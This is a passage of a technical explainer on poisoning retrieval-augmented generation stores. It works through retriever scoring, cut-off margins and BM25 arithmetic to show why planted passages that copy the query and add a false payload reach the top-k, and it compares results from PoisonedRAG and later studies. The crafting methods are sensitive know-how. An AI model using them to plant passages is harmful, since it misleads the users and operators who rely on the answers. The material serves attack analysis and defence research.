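# Why poisoned passages win top-k retrieval

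## Retrieval, scores and poisoned passages

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions using a store of text. A *retriever* scores the stored passages against the user's query and returns the best few. A language model then writes the answer with the query and those passages in its prompt. The term comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). Operators like RAG because they can update the system's information by editing the store, without retraining anything. But anyone who can write to the store may also be able to get text into the prompt. A *poisoned passage* is text that an attacker plants in the store so that the retriever will return it for chosen queries. A *clean passage* is any passage the attacker did not plant or alter.

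### From a text store to a short list

Before any question arrives, the operator splits documents into passages and builds an index, which holds whatever the retriever needs for fast scoring. A *sparse retriever* scores by weighted word overlap, so its index holds word counts. A *dense retriever* uses a neural encoder to turn each text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and compares vectors. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) describes an early dense retriever that encodes every passage once, offline, and stores the vectors using the search library FAISS. When a question arrives, the encoder only has to process the question.

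The retriever then scores the passages and keeps the k with the highest scores. These *top-k* passages are the only ones the language model receives. Typical values of k are small. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) tests two, three and five, while *InceptionRAG* (2026) uses five as the usual setting and ten as a harder test for an attack. By contrast, a standard test bed, also used in *Architecture Matters* (2026), holds about 2.68 million Wikipedia passages of roughly a hundred words each. In a plain pipeline, the score alone determines which passages are retrieved, regardless of who wrote them or whether they are true.

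Dense retrievers mostly use one of two scores. The inner product of a query vector q and a passage vector p multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results:

q · p = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + …

Cosine similarity divides that sum by the lengths of both vectors, which leaves only the angle between them:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

Inner product and cosine similarity can rank the same passages differently. For the query (1, 0) and the passages A = (3, 3) and B = (2, 0.5), the inner product ranks A first, with 3 against 2, while cosine ranks B first, with about 0.97 against 0.71. A points 45 degrees away from the query, but its length gives it the larger inner product. Many systems scale all vectors to length 1 beforehand, which makes the two scores identical.

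BM25, the most common sparse retriever, scores a passage by how often each query word occurs in it. A word that is rare in the store adds more to the score than a common one, each repetition of a word adds less than the last, and a long passage scores lower than a short one with the same counts. Word order has no effect. Hybrid retrieval runs a sparse and a dense retriever side by side and merges their rankings. A reranker is a slower model that processes the query and a passage together and re-sorts a short list of candidates. Doing this for a whole store would be impractical, as *Distilling Knowledge from Reader to Retriever for Question Answering* (2020) points out.

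### What the attacker can and cannot do

In the usual threat model, the attacker can only publish text that ends up in the index. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, assume the attacker cannot change the query, the clean passages, the retriever's parameters or k. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) also holds the language model and any defence fixed. These limits separate corpus poisoning from training-data poisoning, a distinction that Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) draw explicitly in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*. The retriever works as its builders intended, so any advantage the attacker gains has to come from the wording of the planted text.

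It isn't always hard for an attacker to get text into a store. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of malicious edits to Wikipedia, fake news pages that a web crawler collects, and insiders with access to a company's documents. The paper cites an earlier estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents, and describes that estimate as conservative.

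The attacker's knowledge varies more from paper to paper. In the *white-box* setting, the attacker has the retriever's parameters, which is realistic when the operator uses a publicly available model. In the *black-box* setting of Zou and colleagues, the attacker can neither inspect the retriever nor send it queries. In both settings, the attacker cannot read the store and so does not know which clean passages the planted text must outscore.

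The attacker is assumed to know the target question, which is probably the most generous assumption in the model because real users phrase things in their own way. Sung and colleagues tested how much the attack depends on this knowledge, using a hybrid retriever, a top-k of ten and five poisoned passages per query. On 162 longer queries from SciFact, a benchmark of scientific claims, they gave each poisoned passage only two randomly chosen query words, about a fifth of the usable ones. At least one of the five passages still reached the top ten for 39.5% of the queries. With four words, the figure was 89.5%. An attacker who can guess the main terms of a question therefore gets a good part of the benefit of knowing its exact wording, at least against that retriever. Zhong and colleagues dropped the assumption and built passages meant to be retrieved for large numbers of questions the attacker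 had never seen, but they needed white-box access to do it.

The last quantity is the *injection budget*, the number of poisoned passages the attacker plants per target query. It is independent of k, but how the two compare matters a good deal when interpreting a result. Zou and colleagues plant five passages per query. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, allow only one because, they argue, several take more resources to place and are easier to detect.

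### Being retrieved and changing the answer

To succeed, a poisoned passage must enter the top-k and then cause the language model to generate the attacker's intended answer. Zou and colleagues call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. Only the retrieval condition depends on scores. A passage must meet it to influence the answer, but meeting it doesn't guarantee any influence.

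*Exposure*, which measures the first condition, is the share of queries with at least one poisoned passage in the top k. If poisoned text reaches the top five for 90 of 100 queries, exposure is 0.90, whether it fills one place or all five. Pereira and colleagues call this number Poison@k. Zhong and colleagues call it the top-k attack success rate, and so do Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, although neither paper's figure takes answers into account.

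When an attacker targets many queries at once, a passage written for one query can surface for another. *ToxicRAG* (2026) counts these passages as hits. Sung and colleagues report rates both with and without them, and the two can differ widely. They planted five poisoned passages for every query of NFCorpus, a medical collection, and searched it with an older vector method called latent semantic analysis. A query's own poisoned passages reached the top ten in 80.5% of cases, and poisoned passages of any kind did so in 96.6%.

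In most work on RAG, *attack success rate* is the share of targeted questions for which the system's final answer is the one the attacker chose. Papers count these answers differently, so their rates are hard to compare directly. Zou and colleagues count any output that contains the chosen answer as a string, which would include an output that mentions the answer only to reject it. Their manual check usually came within five points of the automatic count. The largest gap was eight points, for the white-box attack on a small open model, Vicuna-7B (0.96 by the automatic count, 0.88 by hand). *Divide and Doubt* does not count outputs that also contain the correct answer, and *ToxicRAG* leaves out questions that the system already answered the attacker's way before the poisoning.

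The third measure, nDCG@10, measures how highly the relevant passages rank in the top ten. *Resources for Brewing BEIR* (2023) describes it as a standard metric of BEIR, a widely used collection of retrieval benchmarks. With yes-or-no relevance labels, the formula in *LaPraDoR* (2022) gives each relevant passage at rank i in the top ten a score of 1/log₂(i + 1), then divides the total by the highest possible total. If a query has only one relevant passage, that passage scores 1 in first place. Five poisoned passages inserted above it push it down to sixth, where it scores 1/log₂ 7, or about 0.36.

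That example is close to what happens in practice. Sung and colleagues planted five passages per query in SciFact, and BM25's nDCG@10 dropped from 0.662 to 0.255, which is 39% of its clean value. Recall, the share of relevant passages found anywhere in the top ten, fell only from 0.781 to 0.718. Most of the relevant passages were still in the top ten, but about five places lower. A system that kept five passages instead of ten would probably have lost most of them.

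### How PoisonedRAG builds its passages

PoisonedRAG (2024; USENIX Security 2025) introduced an attack that much of the later work extends, uses for comparison or defends against. For instance, *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) presents a method for tracing poisoned text and tests it on both versions of the PoisonedRAG attack.

For each target question, the attacker plants five passages, each with two parts. The *query anchor* repeats or imitates the query to meet the retrieval condition. In the black-box version, it is the question word for word. The *payload* is about thirty words that a language model wrote to support the wrong answer, and it is meant to meet the generation condition. In the paper's running example, the question is who runs OpenAI, and the payload is a claim that Tim Cook left Apple for the job.

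Copying the question rests on a guess about retrievers in general, namely that no text resembles a question more than the question itself. The white-box version replaces the guess with a calculation. If S is the anchor, I the payload and Q the question, the attacker keeps I and looks for the S that maximises

Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(S ⊕ I))

where f_Q and f_T are the retriever's encoders for questions and passages, Sim is its similarity score, and ⊕ joins the two texts. The formula contains no clean passage, so the attacker is raising a score without knowing how high it needs to be.

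Zou and colleagues tested both versions on 100 factual questions from each of three benchmarks: Natural Questions, HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several documents) and MS-MARCO (which comes from web search). The retriever was Contriever, a dense model that scored passages by inner product and returned the top five (k = 5). Since the attacker also planted five passages, the paper's retrieval figure is the share of returned passages that were poisoned. They also planted each half of the passage on its own. In each cell of the table, the first number is that share and the second is the attack success rate, measured on answers written by Google's PaLM 2.

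| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1.00 / 0.03 | 1.00 / 0.06 | 1.00 / 0.02 |
| Payload only | 0.48 / 0.69 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.36 / 0.57 |
| Question, then payload | 0.96 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.89 / 0.91 |

The bare question takes every place but changes almost no answers, which clearly separates the two conditions. Adding the payload slightly weakens retrieval, but the anchor more than makes up for this on two of the benchmarks. On HotpotQA the anchor was hardly needed, perhaps because its questions are so specific that few clean passages match them as well as a short text written about exactly that question. Poisoned text also need not dominate the list to change answers. On MS-MARCO, the payload alone held fewer than two places in five on average and still changed 57% of the answers.

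The choice of score made little difference to the black-box passages, which copy the question. They held 96% of the top-k places on Natural Questions with either inner product or cosine. The white-box passages on MS-MARCO fell from 94% of the places with inner product to 76% with cosine, although Zou and colleagues call the results similar for both versions of the attack. The drop is possibly because an optimised anchor can raise its inner-product score by lengthening its vector, and cosine removes that gain.

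The answer figures need more caution than the retrieval figures. PaLM 2 and the other models in the study are several generations old, and newer ones may handle conflicting evidence differently, whereas the retriever's ranking does not depend on the language model. The default setting also favors the attacker. With five passages planted and five retrieved, the language model receives almost nothing else, and Zou and colleagues found that the success rate falls as k rises above five. Zhang and colleagues examined 50 Natural Questions queries without any attack and found that most had fewer than three relevant passages in the top five, so five poisoned passages easily outnumber the genuine evidence. Their own attack uses only one poisoned passage, which still begins with the question.

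The size of the store made little difference. When Zou and colleagues moved the same target questions to a Wikipedia store of 21,015,324 passages, nearly eight times the size of the Natural Questions one, the black-box passages for the Natural Questions set still held 95% of the top-k places. Whether a planted passage is retrieved depends on how its score compares with those of the few best-scoring clean passages for its question, so the millions of lower-scoring passages have no effect.

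## How small a score advantage is enough

A single poisoned passage enters the top k if it scores higher than the clean passage in k-th place, whose score is the *cut-off*. The poisoned passage's score minus the cut-off is its *cut-off margin*, and any positive margin is enough. For a poisoned passage to rank first, the *lead margin*, which is the best poisoned score minus the best clean score, must be positive.

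Suppose k is 5 and the best clean passages for a query score 0.71, 0.69, 0.68, 0.66, 0.65, 0.64, 0.63 and 0.61. The cut-off is then 0.65. The attacker plants either passage A, which scores 0.67, or passage B, which scores 0.72.

| Planted passage | Score | Rank | Cut-off margin | Lead margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 4 | +0.02 | −0.04 |
| B | 0.72 | 1 | +0.07 | +0.01 |

A and B push out the same clean passage, the one at 0.65. Either way, the language model receives one poisoned passage and the same four clean ones, in a different order. (If the attacker planted both, the 0.66 passage would go too.)

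For a given query and k, the two margins differ by the best clean score minus the k-th best, which here is 0.71 − 0.65 = 0.06. When the clean scores are this close, a passage that barely makes the top k is also close to first place.

### Why the size of the margin drops out

*ScoreShield* (2026), a paper on releasing similarity scores privately, formally defines the selection rule as sorting the passages by decreasing score, breaking exact ties in favour of the lower index number, and keeping the first k. The rule does not depend on how far apart two scores are. In the example, a passage at 0.651 beats the cut-off by 0.001 and enters in fifth place, while a passage at 0.95 beats it by 0.3 and enters in first, but either one removes the 0.65 passage. The size of the lead can still matter after selection, in systems that weight passages by a softmax of their scores.

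Any order-preserving rescaling of the scores therefore leaves the list unchanged. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, fitted increasing functions that translate the cosines of six embedding models into a human rating scale. The calibrated scores are easier to interpret, but the passages would keep their order, so A would still be fourth.

Attackers can build the same rule into their objective. In *DeRAG*, Wang and Yu (2025) study an attack that appends text to the query instead of planting passages. Their loss is the k-th largest similarity score minus the target passage's score, with negative values set to zero. It reaches zero exactly when the target ranks k-th or better, so raising the target's score further does not reduce the loss.

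Some systems also use the scores to filter passages. *The Magnitude Mirage* (Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) notes that frameworks such as LangChain and LlamaIndex can discard passages below a fixed similarity, or floor, and *ScoreShield* uses a floor of 0.35 with a k of 20. A floor does little against a passage that already scores high enough to enter the top k. A floor high enough to exclude A would also exclude the clean passages at 0.66 and 0.65, and one high enough to exclude B would exclude every passage. A floor is more useful when a query has few good clean matches. If the fifth-best clean passage scores only 0.20, a floor of 0.35 means the attacker's passage has to reach 0.35 rather than just beat 0.20.

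### How closely clean scores are packed

Under the selection rule, a planted passage is retrieved if its score exceeds the cut-off by any margin. When people say a small advantage is enough, they often make the stronger claim that a small improvement to a planted passage will usually turn a miss into a hit. That claim holds only if clean scores lie close together near the cut-off, the attacker can aim the text at the query, and no later stage rescores the passages.

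The first premise matters because a passage gains one place for every clean score it overtakes. In the running example, a rise from 0.645 to 0.695 overtakes four clean passages and moves the planted one from sixth place to second. If the clean scores were 0.85, 0.74, 0.65, 0.57 and 0.50, the same rise would overtake only one and move it from fourth to third. Neighbouring scores are about 0.014 apart on average in the first list and about 0.09 apart in the second. With k = 5, the rise brings the planted passage into the top five in the first case, but in the second it was already there, 0.145 above the cut-off.

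Holdcroft and colleagues provide some evidence on when real lists are flat. Across 11 retrievers and 28 datasets, they measured the gap between the best score and the k-th best, which equals the difference between the two margins when all the passages are clean. They tested whether this gap predicts a successful search, meaning one with at least one relevant passage among the k. Successful searches tended to have a passage that scored clearly above the rest, and failed ones tended to have many passages with similar scores.

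The link between a larger gap and a successful search is only moderate. With k = 25, a randomly chosen successful search had a larger gap than a randomly chosen failed one about 72 to 81% of the time (50% would be chance) for dense retrievers on four BEIR datasets. On BRIGHT, a benchmark whose queries need logical reasoning, the figure was only about 60 to 65%. The study involved no attacks, but it suggests that a small rise in score moves a passage up the most places when the store holds no good answer to the query, which is also when there would be the least to contradict a false passage.

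Many embedding models produce scores in a narrow range, which may suggest tight packing but doesn't establish it. The model card for Hugging Face's *e5 small v2* gives a usual range of about 0.7 to 1.0 and attributes it to the low temperature used in training (the temperature is the number by which scores are divided before a softmax). *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026) treats 0.71 as a strong match for BGE-small, but notes that most pairs of distinct texts score near 0.85 with E5-small. In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026), the cosine similarities between survey answers and a set of reference statements typically fell within a range only 0.05 to 0.10 wide.

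But a model that compresses the clean scores compresses the poisoned score too. Suppose a model turned every score s in the running example into 0.7 + 0.2s. The cut-off would become 0.830 and A would score 0.834. A's cut-off margin would shrink from 0.02 to 0.004, but A would still be fourth. The rise from 0.645 to 0.695 would shrink from 0.05 to 0.01, but it would still move the passage up four places. Spacing therefore matters relative to how far an attacker can move a passage's score by rewording it, and none of these sources measured that. It probably differs from query to query, since *Selecting which Dense Retriever to use for Zero-Shot Search* (2023) notes that score distributions vary across queries even within one model.

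### Aiming at the query, and scoring twice

The second premise holds up well when the attacker knows the wording of the query. Sung and colleagues planted one passage per query, containing the full query, and searched with a hybrid retriever. The passage reached the top ten for every SciFact query and for 88.9% of NFCorpus queries. Planting five passages per query raised the NFCorpus figure only to 91.0%. The extra passages mostly pushed clean ones down the list. On SciFact, nDCG@10 fell from 0.465 before the attack to 0.328 with one poisoned passage and 0.183 with five.

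The result also held when Sung and colleagues repeated the five-passage test with BGE-small, a dense retriever, instead of word matching. Passages containing only the query reached the top ten for every query in both collections. Adding a payload reduced this to 98.8% of queries in NFCorpus.

*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) examined the poisoned text released with five attacks and found that every passage aimed at a particular question was stored with the full question in it. Tests in which the attacker knows only part of the query are rarer, and their results are easy to misread. On NFCorpus, Sung and colleagues gave each passage only two randomly chosen query words and got poisoned text into the top ten for 84.8% of queries. But NFCorpus queries average only about two and a half usable words, so two words were most of the query. The 39.5% they measured on long SciFact queries better indicates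 how well an attacker can do with a rough guess at the query.

An attacker may also lack access to the retriever's encoder. Li, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Token-Level Precise Attack on RAG*, filter their planted passages using the lowest score among the passages originally retrieved, which is the cut-off. They count a retrieval success when the planted passage's similarity to the query, divided by that of a clean passage, is greater than 1 (for A against the 0.65 passage, the ratio is about 1.03). On Natural Questions, between 84 and 100% of planted passages succeeded when the attacker had the real encoder, depending on which language model wrote them. When the attacker used a different, publicly available encoder instead, the range was 66 to 79%. Unlike the attacker in PoisonedRAG, this one starts from the clean passages that the system retrieves and can use them to estimate the cut-off.

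These results are strong evidence for aiming, but weaker evidence that attackers rely on a *small* advantage. Exposure shows only that a passage scored above the cut-off, not by how much. A passage that repeats the whole question might clear the cut-off by a wide margin, and then it hardly matters how closely the clean scores are packed.

The third premise is true by construction for a plain pipeline, but false for any pipeline with a reranker. A reranker rescores the candidates and so creates a new cut-off, which means a first-stage lead of 0.02 only helps a passage become a candidate. The attacker in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) therefore has to get poisoned text through both retrieval and reranking. Reranking doesn't necessarily favour clean text, though, because rerankers may share the retriever's bias toward word overlap, as the title of *Language Model Re-rankers are Fooled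 by Lexical Similarities* (2025) implies.

### Margins across 432 pipelines

Pereira and colleagues directly measured the lead margin, which they call Score Margin, in 432 pipeline configurations. These covered every combination of two datasets, three retrievers, three values of k, three database set-ups, two chunk sizes, two chunk overlaps and two language models. The retrievers were BM25, the dense retriever BGE, and a graph-based retriever that follows links between documents. The study used 100 question pairs, matched for similarity between HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. Each poisoned passage opened with a sentence containing both the question and the false claim, then repeated key terms from the question.

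They fitted a linear regression to each outcome. A coefficient gives the average change in the outcome when one setting changes and the rest stay the same, starting from a baseline with BM25, HotpotQA and k = 2. An exposure coefficient of −0.170 means the share of queries for which poisoned text reached the list fell by 17 percentage points. Poison rank is the position of the highest-ranked poisoned passage, so a positive coefficient means that passage sat lower in the list. The paper reports only the five largest coefficients for each outcome and marks the rest with a dash.

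| Change from the baseline | Exposure | Poison rank | Lead margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE instead of BM25 | −0.040 | – | −0.402 |
| Graph-based instead of BM25 | −0.170 | +0.475 | −0.317 |
| MS-MARCO instead of HotpotQA | −0.103 | +0.338 | −0.114 |
| k = 3 instead of 2 | +0.042 | – | – |
| k = 5 instead of 2 | +0.092 | +0.816 | −0.035 |

Exposure and rank mean the same thing for every retriever, but lead margins can't be compared directly because each is in the units of its own score, and a cosine cannot exceed 1 while a BM25 score has no fixed upper limit. BGE looks like the safest of the three retrievers by lead margin, but on exposure it is only four percentage points better than BM25 and much worse than the graph-based retriever.

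Pereira and colleagues do not report putting the margins on a common scale. Raw BM25 scores often run above ten, so a difference of only 0.4 may mean the scores were rescaled, but the paper doesn't describe this. Even if each retriever's scores were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a margin of 0.1 might not mean the same thing for two retrievers. We therefore can't tell from the −0.402 how much harder BGE is to attack, or how close its poisoned passages came to missing the list. The MS-MARCO coefficient has a milder version of this problem because it averages margins from all three retrievers, but it agrees in direction with exposure and rank.

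The coefficients for k need care for a different reason. By definition, the lead margin doesn't depend on k, so passage A trails the best clean passage by 0.04 whether the system returns two passages or five. The coefficient of −0.035 for the margin probably reflects how the study computed it. If the study used only retrieved passages, A would contribute no margin at k = 2, where it isn't retrieved, and a negative one at k = 5. The same effect would explain most of the change in poison rank, because a list of five can include poisoned passages ranked third to fifth, which a list of two leaves out.

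Results also varied widely around these averages, depending on the combination of settings. HotpotQA had much larger lead margins than MS-MARCO, particularly with the graph-based retriever, even though that retriever lowered the margin on average. Exposure on HotpotQA was also close to its maximum at the larger values of k, so no setting could raise it much further. The database set-ups had the largest effects on rank. Adding a second, clean copy of the dataset pushed the best poisoned passage down by 1.69 places on average, but its effect on exposure was too small to be listed.

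A second experiment by the same group gives another reason for caution about the margin coefficients. Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026), in *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, tested 108 configurations with the same datasets, retrievers and values of k, but with weaker poison. They planted five passages per question, and by default only about a fifth of each passage served the false claim. The passages used key terms from the question instead of repeating it in full. The lead-margin coefficient for BGE shrank from −0.402 to −0.050, and the one for k = 5 changed sign, from −0.035 to +0.055. Passages that copy less of the question should lead by less under BM25, which could explain the change in the BGE coefficient. But a difference in how the two studies scaled their scores would have a similar effect, and we can't distinguish the two explanations from the published numbers.

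### What a larger k does

For a fixed query and store, raising k can never lower exposure, because the top three passages are also in the top five. In the running example, the cut-off is 0.69 at k = 2, 0.68 at k = 3, 0.65 at k = 5 and 0.61 at k = 8. With the same text, Passage A misses the list at k = 3 but makes it at k = 5. In the two experiments, raising k from 2 to 5 increased exposure by 0.092 with the direct attack and by 0.141 with the weaker, distributed one. The larger effect with weak poison makes sense because more of those passages are likely to score slightly too low for a short list.

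The effect on the answer is less certain, because a single poisoned passage is half of what the language model receives at k = 2 and only a fifth at k = 5. In the 432-configuration study, the coefficients for k were too small to be among the five listed for attack success rate, the smallest of which was 0.044 in size. Using k = 5 therefore changed attack success by at most about half as much as it changed exposure. Dilution by clean passages would explain this. Another possible explanation is that a larger k adds exposure only on queries where the poisoned passage ranked lower and was perhaps less convincing. In the attacker's favour, the models declined to answer less often when they received more passages, by 5.4 percentage points at k = 5, which left more answers for the poison to influence.

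With five poisoned passages per question, retrieving more passages no longer necessarily dilutes the poison, because the added places can go to other poisoned passages. In the distributed attack, raising k from 2 to 5 increased attack success by 0.076. Zou and colleagues planted five passages and found that success fell once k exceeded five, which is consistent with this explanation because any places beyond the fifth had to go to clean text.

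The effect of k also depended on the retriever and the dataset. The largest interaction in the distributed experiment was for BGE on MS-MARCO at k = 5, where attack success was 0.142 higher than the separate effects of those settings and their pairwise combinations would predict. BGE lowered the lead margin on average in that experiment, so it may have ranked many weak poisoned passages just below the top two but within the top five.

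## Why repeating the question works against word matching

Pereira and colleagues compared three retrievers across 432 pipelines and found that BM25 had the highest average exposure, with the dense retriever BGE close behind. BM25 gives a high score to any short text that contains all the words of the question, whatever else it contains. An attacker can write such a text without access to the retriever or the store.

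### The BM25 formula

BM25 scores a passage D against a query Q by adding up a contribution from each query word t:

score(Q, D) = Σ IDF(t) × w(t, D)

w(t, D) = f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L))

In the second line, f is the number of times t occurs in D, and L is the length of D divided by the average passage length in the store. The operator chooses the constants k₁ and b. The examples below use the common values k₁ = 1.2 and b = 0.75. (Some versions drop the factor k₁ + 1, which scales every score equally and leaves the ranking unchanged.)

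*Inverse document frequency*, or IDF, measures how rare a word is in the store. If n of the N stored passages contain the word, a standard formula is

IDF(t) = ln((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

In a store of 5,183 passages, a word that occurs in five of them has an IDF of 6.85, and a word that occurs in 500 has an IDF of 2.24. Matching the rarer word therefore counts about three times as much. The formula gives negative values for words that occur in more than half of the passages, such as "the", so implementations usually remove these words or adjust the formula.

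The diminishing return on repeated words is called *saturation*. The weight w stays below k₁ + 1, which is 2.20 when k₁ is 1.2, however often the word occurs. The constant k₁ sets how quickly the returns diminish. In a passage of average length, the first occurrence supplies 45% of the maximum when k₁ is 1.2 but only a third when k₁ is 2, so repetition can add more at the higher value.

*Length normalisation* adjusts for passage length, because long passages contain more words of every kind. Setting b to 0 turns the adjustment off, and setting it to 1 applies it in full. The table shows w for passages of three lengths.

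| Occurrences of the word | 0.3 × average length | Average length | 3 × average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 1.38 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 1.85 | 1.57 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 2.08 | 1.96 | 1.69 |

### Covering the question

Suppose a query has five words with the same IDF, and scores are in units of that IDF. An attacker writes a passage 0.3 times the average length, with room for five query words. The passage scores 1.97 if it uses one of the words five times and 7.01 if it uses each word once. Repeating a single word can never raise its score above 2.20, so a short passage scores much higher by covering the whole query than by repeating part of it.

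Saturation limits keyword stuffing, which *Illusions of Relevance* (Tamber and Lin, 2025) describes as a way of manipulating earlier search systems. If w equalled the number of occurrences, thirty copies of a word would count thirty times as much as one. But saturation does little to stop an attacker who copies the question, because each word only has to occur once.

Clean passages have trouble matching that score. One of average length that contains all five query words once scores 5.00, and one that contains each of them twice scores 6.88. A third occurrence of one word would raise the 6.88 to 7.07, barely enough to beat the short planted passage. But many clean passages lack some of the words, because their writers never saw the question and used their own vocabulary. A passage that contains only three of the five words, even if each appears twice, scores 4.13.

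The black-box passages in PoisonedRAG have similar proportions to the planted one. A ten-word question with a payload of about thirty words comes to forty words, and the passages in the Natural Questions store average roughly a hundred. Under BM25, each question word would then have a weight of about 1.33. (Zou and colleagues ran their main tests with a dense retriever, so this is only arithmetic.)

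A second copy of the question helps less than the first, partly because of saturation and partly because each copy makes the passage longer. With a ten-word question and a fifty-word payload in a store where passages average 200 words, one copy gives each question word a weight of 1.40. A second copy raises that to 1.68 and a third to 1.80.

Text that shares no words with the query scores zero under BM25, even if an embedding model places it close to the query. *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* (2025) tested fifty passages made with HotFlip, which swaps a passage's tokens to optimise it against a particular embedding model. The passages were optimised against the dense retriever GTR-base and planted in NFCorpus, and they had a success rate of zero in BM25's top twenty. They also failed completely against two other dense retrievers, so the result partly reflects how poorly HotFlip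 passages transfer to other models. The paper's own method transferred well to BM25, which the paper attributes to the important query words in the passages that method produces.

### Testing the question and the payload separately

Sung and colleagues tested how much of a poisoned passage's effect comes from the copied question and how much from the text that follows it. They used 300 queries from SciFact and 323 from NFCorpus, and planted five passages for one query at a time. In the first version, the passages contained only the question. In the second, they also contained a payload from BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in text that a language model will read. In the third, the researchers replaced the payload with neutral text cut to the same length, taken from irrelevant documents in the same collection that had no BM25 match with the query.

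The searches used BM25, latent semantic analysis (LSA), a hybrid of the two, and BGE-small. LSA compresses word counts into a short vector, here of 64 numbers, so that words from similar documents get similar values. The table gives nDCG@10; lower values mean the poisoned passages did more damage to the ranking. The last column gives exposure in the top ten for the version with the payload. For the first three retrievers, the question-only and neutral-text figures come from combining the published scores with the published differences between versions.

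| Collection and retriever | No attack | Question only | Question and payload | Question and neutral text | Exposure with payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, BM25 | 0.662 | 0.255 | 0.255 | 0.255 | 100% |
| SciFact, LSA | 0.295 | 0.118 | 0.119 | 0.131 | 100% |
| SciFact, hybrid | 0.465 | 0.183 | 0.183 | 0.194 | 100% |
| SciFact, BGE-small | 0.713 | 0.269 | 0.271 | – | 100% |
| NFCorpus, BM25 | 0.308 | 0.177 | 0.181 | 0.181 | 87.6% |
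| NFCorpus, LSA | 0.221 | 0.086 | 0.131 | 0.168 | 82.4% |
| NFCorpus, hybrid | 0.267 | 0.122 | 0.160 | 0.197 | 91.0% |
| NFCorpus, BGE-small | 0.345 | 0.137 | 0.205 | – | 98.8% |

With BM25, the copied question accounts for almost all of the damage. Adding the payload changed nDCG by 0.0000 on SciFact and by 0.0039 on NFCorpus. Payload words that are not in the query add nothing to the BM25 score, so they affect it only by making the passage longer, which lowers it. In the earlier example, each word of a ten-word question has a weight of 1.64 when the question stands alone, and adding fifty words of payload reduces that to 1.40. This 14% loss changes the ranking only if a clean passage scores between the poisoned passage's scores with and without the payload, which seems to be rare when the query is long.

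The comparison between payload and neutral text is less informative for BM25, because the two versions should score the same by construction. Both contain the same question and have the same length, and the neutral text adds no query words. Any difference has to come from details such as a query word in the payload. The measured difference was zero on SciFact and 0.0004 on NFCorpus, so the comparison mainly confirms that the experiment worked as intended.

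The BIPIA payloads, such as instructions to translate text or write it backwards, are also unrelated to the queries. A false claim about the subject of the question would probably repeat some of its words. In a short passage, a second occurrence of a word adds 0.31 times the word's IDF to the score, which could make up for the added length. The finding that the payload has little effect on the BM25 score therefore applies to off-topic instructions, while a payload like those in PoisonedRAG might raise the score.

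BM25 exposure on NFCorpus was only 87.6%, even though every poisoned passage contained the full query. The collection's short queries are a likely reason. When the query is a single word, any clean passage containing that word matches the whole query. A clean passage of average length that uses the word three times has a weight of 1.57, compared with 1.40 for a short poisoned passage that uses it once. Ten such clean passages would keep the poisoned passage out of the top ten.

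On NFCorpus, the added text affected the other retrievers more. The payload weakened the attack there, raising nDCG by 0.045 with LSA, 0.038 with the hybrid and 0.068 with BGE-small. On SciFact, it made almost no difference. Query length could again explain this. SciFact queries are full-sentence claims that make up a good part of the planted passage, whereas the two or three words of an NFCorpus query make up only a small part. A retriever that condenses the whole passage into one vector would then place the NFCorpus passage further from its query.

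Neutral text weakened the attack more than the payload did, lowering exposure by a further 13.3 percentage points with LSA on NFCorpus. Sung and colleagues conclude that these retrievers respond to added text in general and that nothing about malicious instructions helps a passage get retrieved. The neutral text came from the collection that LSA was fitted on, so it may have moved the passage towards a different medical topic. Many of the payload's words may have had little effect in the model.

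Copying the question doesn't always work against dense retrievers, despite BGE-small's results in the table. Tamber and Lin inserted a query at the start of random passages from MS-MARCO and searched with BGE-base, a larger model from the same family. With one copy of the query, the passage reached the top five only 1.6% of the time. Two copies raised this to 28.5% and three to 42.9%. When they inserted only the query's keywords three times, without common words like "the" and "of", the figure fell to 19.4%, although BM25 would score the two versions almost identically. Their test was harder than the one in the table because it used a single planted passage, a shorter list of results and a store of millions of passages.

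Store size is also a limitation of the BM25 results. SciFact has 5,183 documents and NFCorpus has 3,633. A much larger store would contain more clean passages that happen to match most of a query's words, so the 100% exposure on SciFact might not carry over.

Sung and colleagues also kept the IDF values and average length from the clean store, whereas a live system would eventually recalculate them. This difference probably matters less. If a query word occurs in five of the 5,183 clean documents and the attacker adds five passages that contain it, its IDF would drop from 6.85 to 6.20. But that drop would reduce the word's contribution to the score by the same proportion in every passage that contains it, clean or poisoned.

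### How much of the question the attacker needs

An attacker who has to guess a question's wording will get only some of the words right. In the five-word example, a short planted passage with two query words scores 2.80. That beats a clean passage of average length with two query words twice each (2.75) but loses to one with three query words once each (3.00). With four query words, the planted passage scores 5.61 and beats a clean passage that contains all five once. Whether a partial guess is enough therefore depends on how many query words the tenth-best clean passage contains.

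In the partial-query test described earlier, Sung and colleagues drew two or four words at random from each query, excluding common words, words of one or two letters, and words that did not occur in the clean store. The table shows exposure with the hybrid retriever and five passages per query.

| Queries | Number | Usable words per query | Two words: share of query | Two words: exposure | Four words: share of query | Four words: exposure |
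|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
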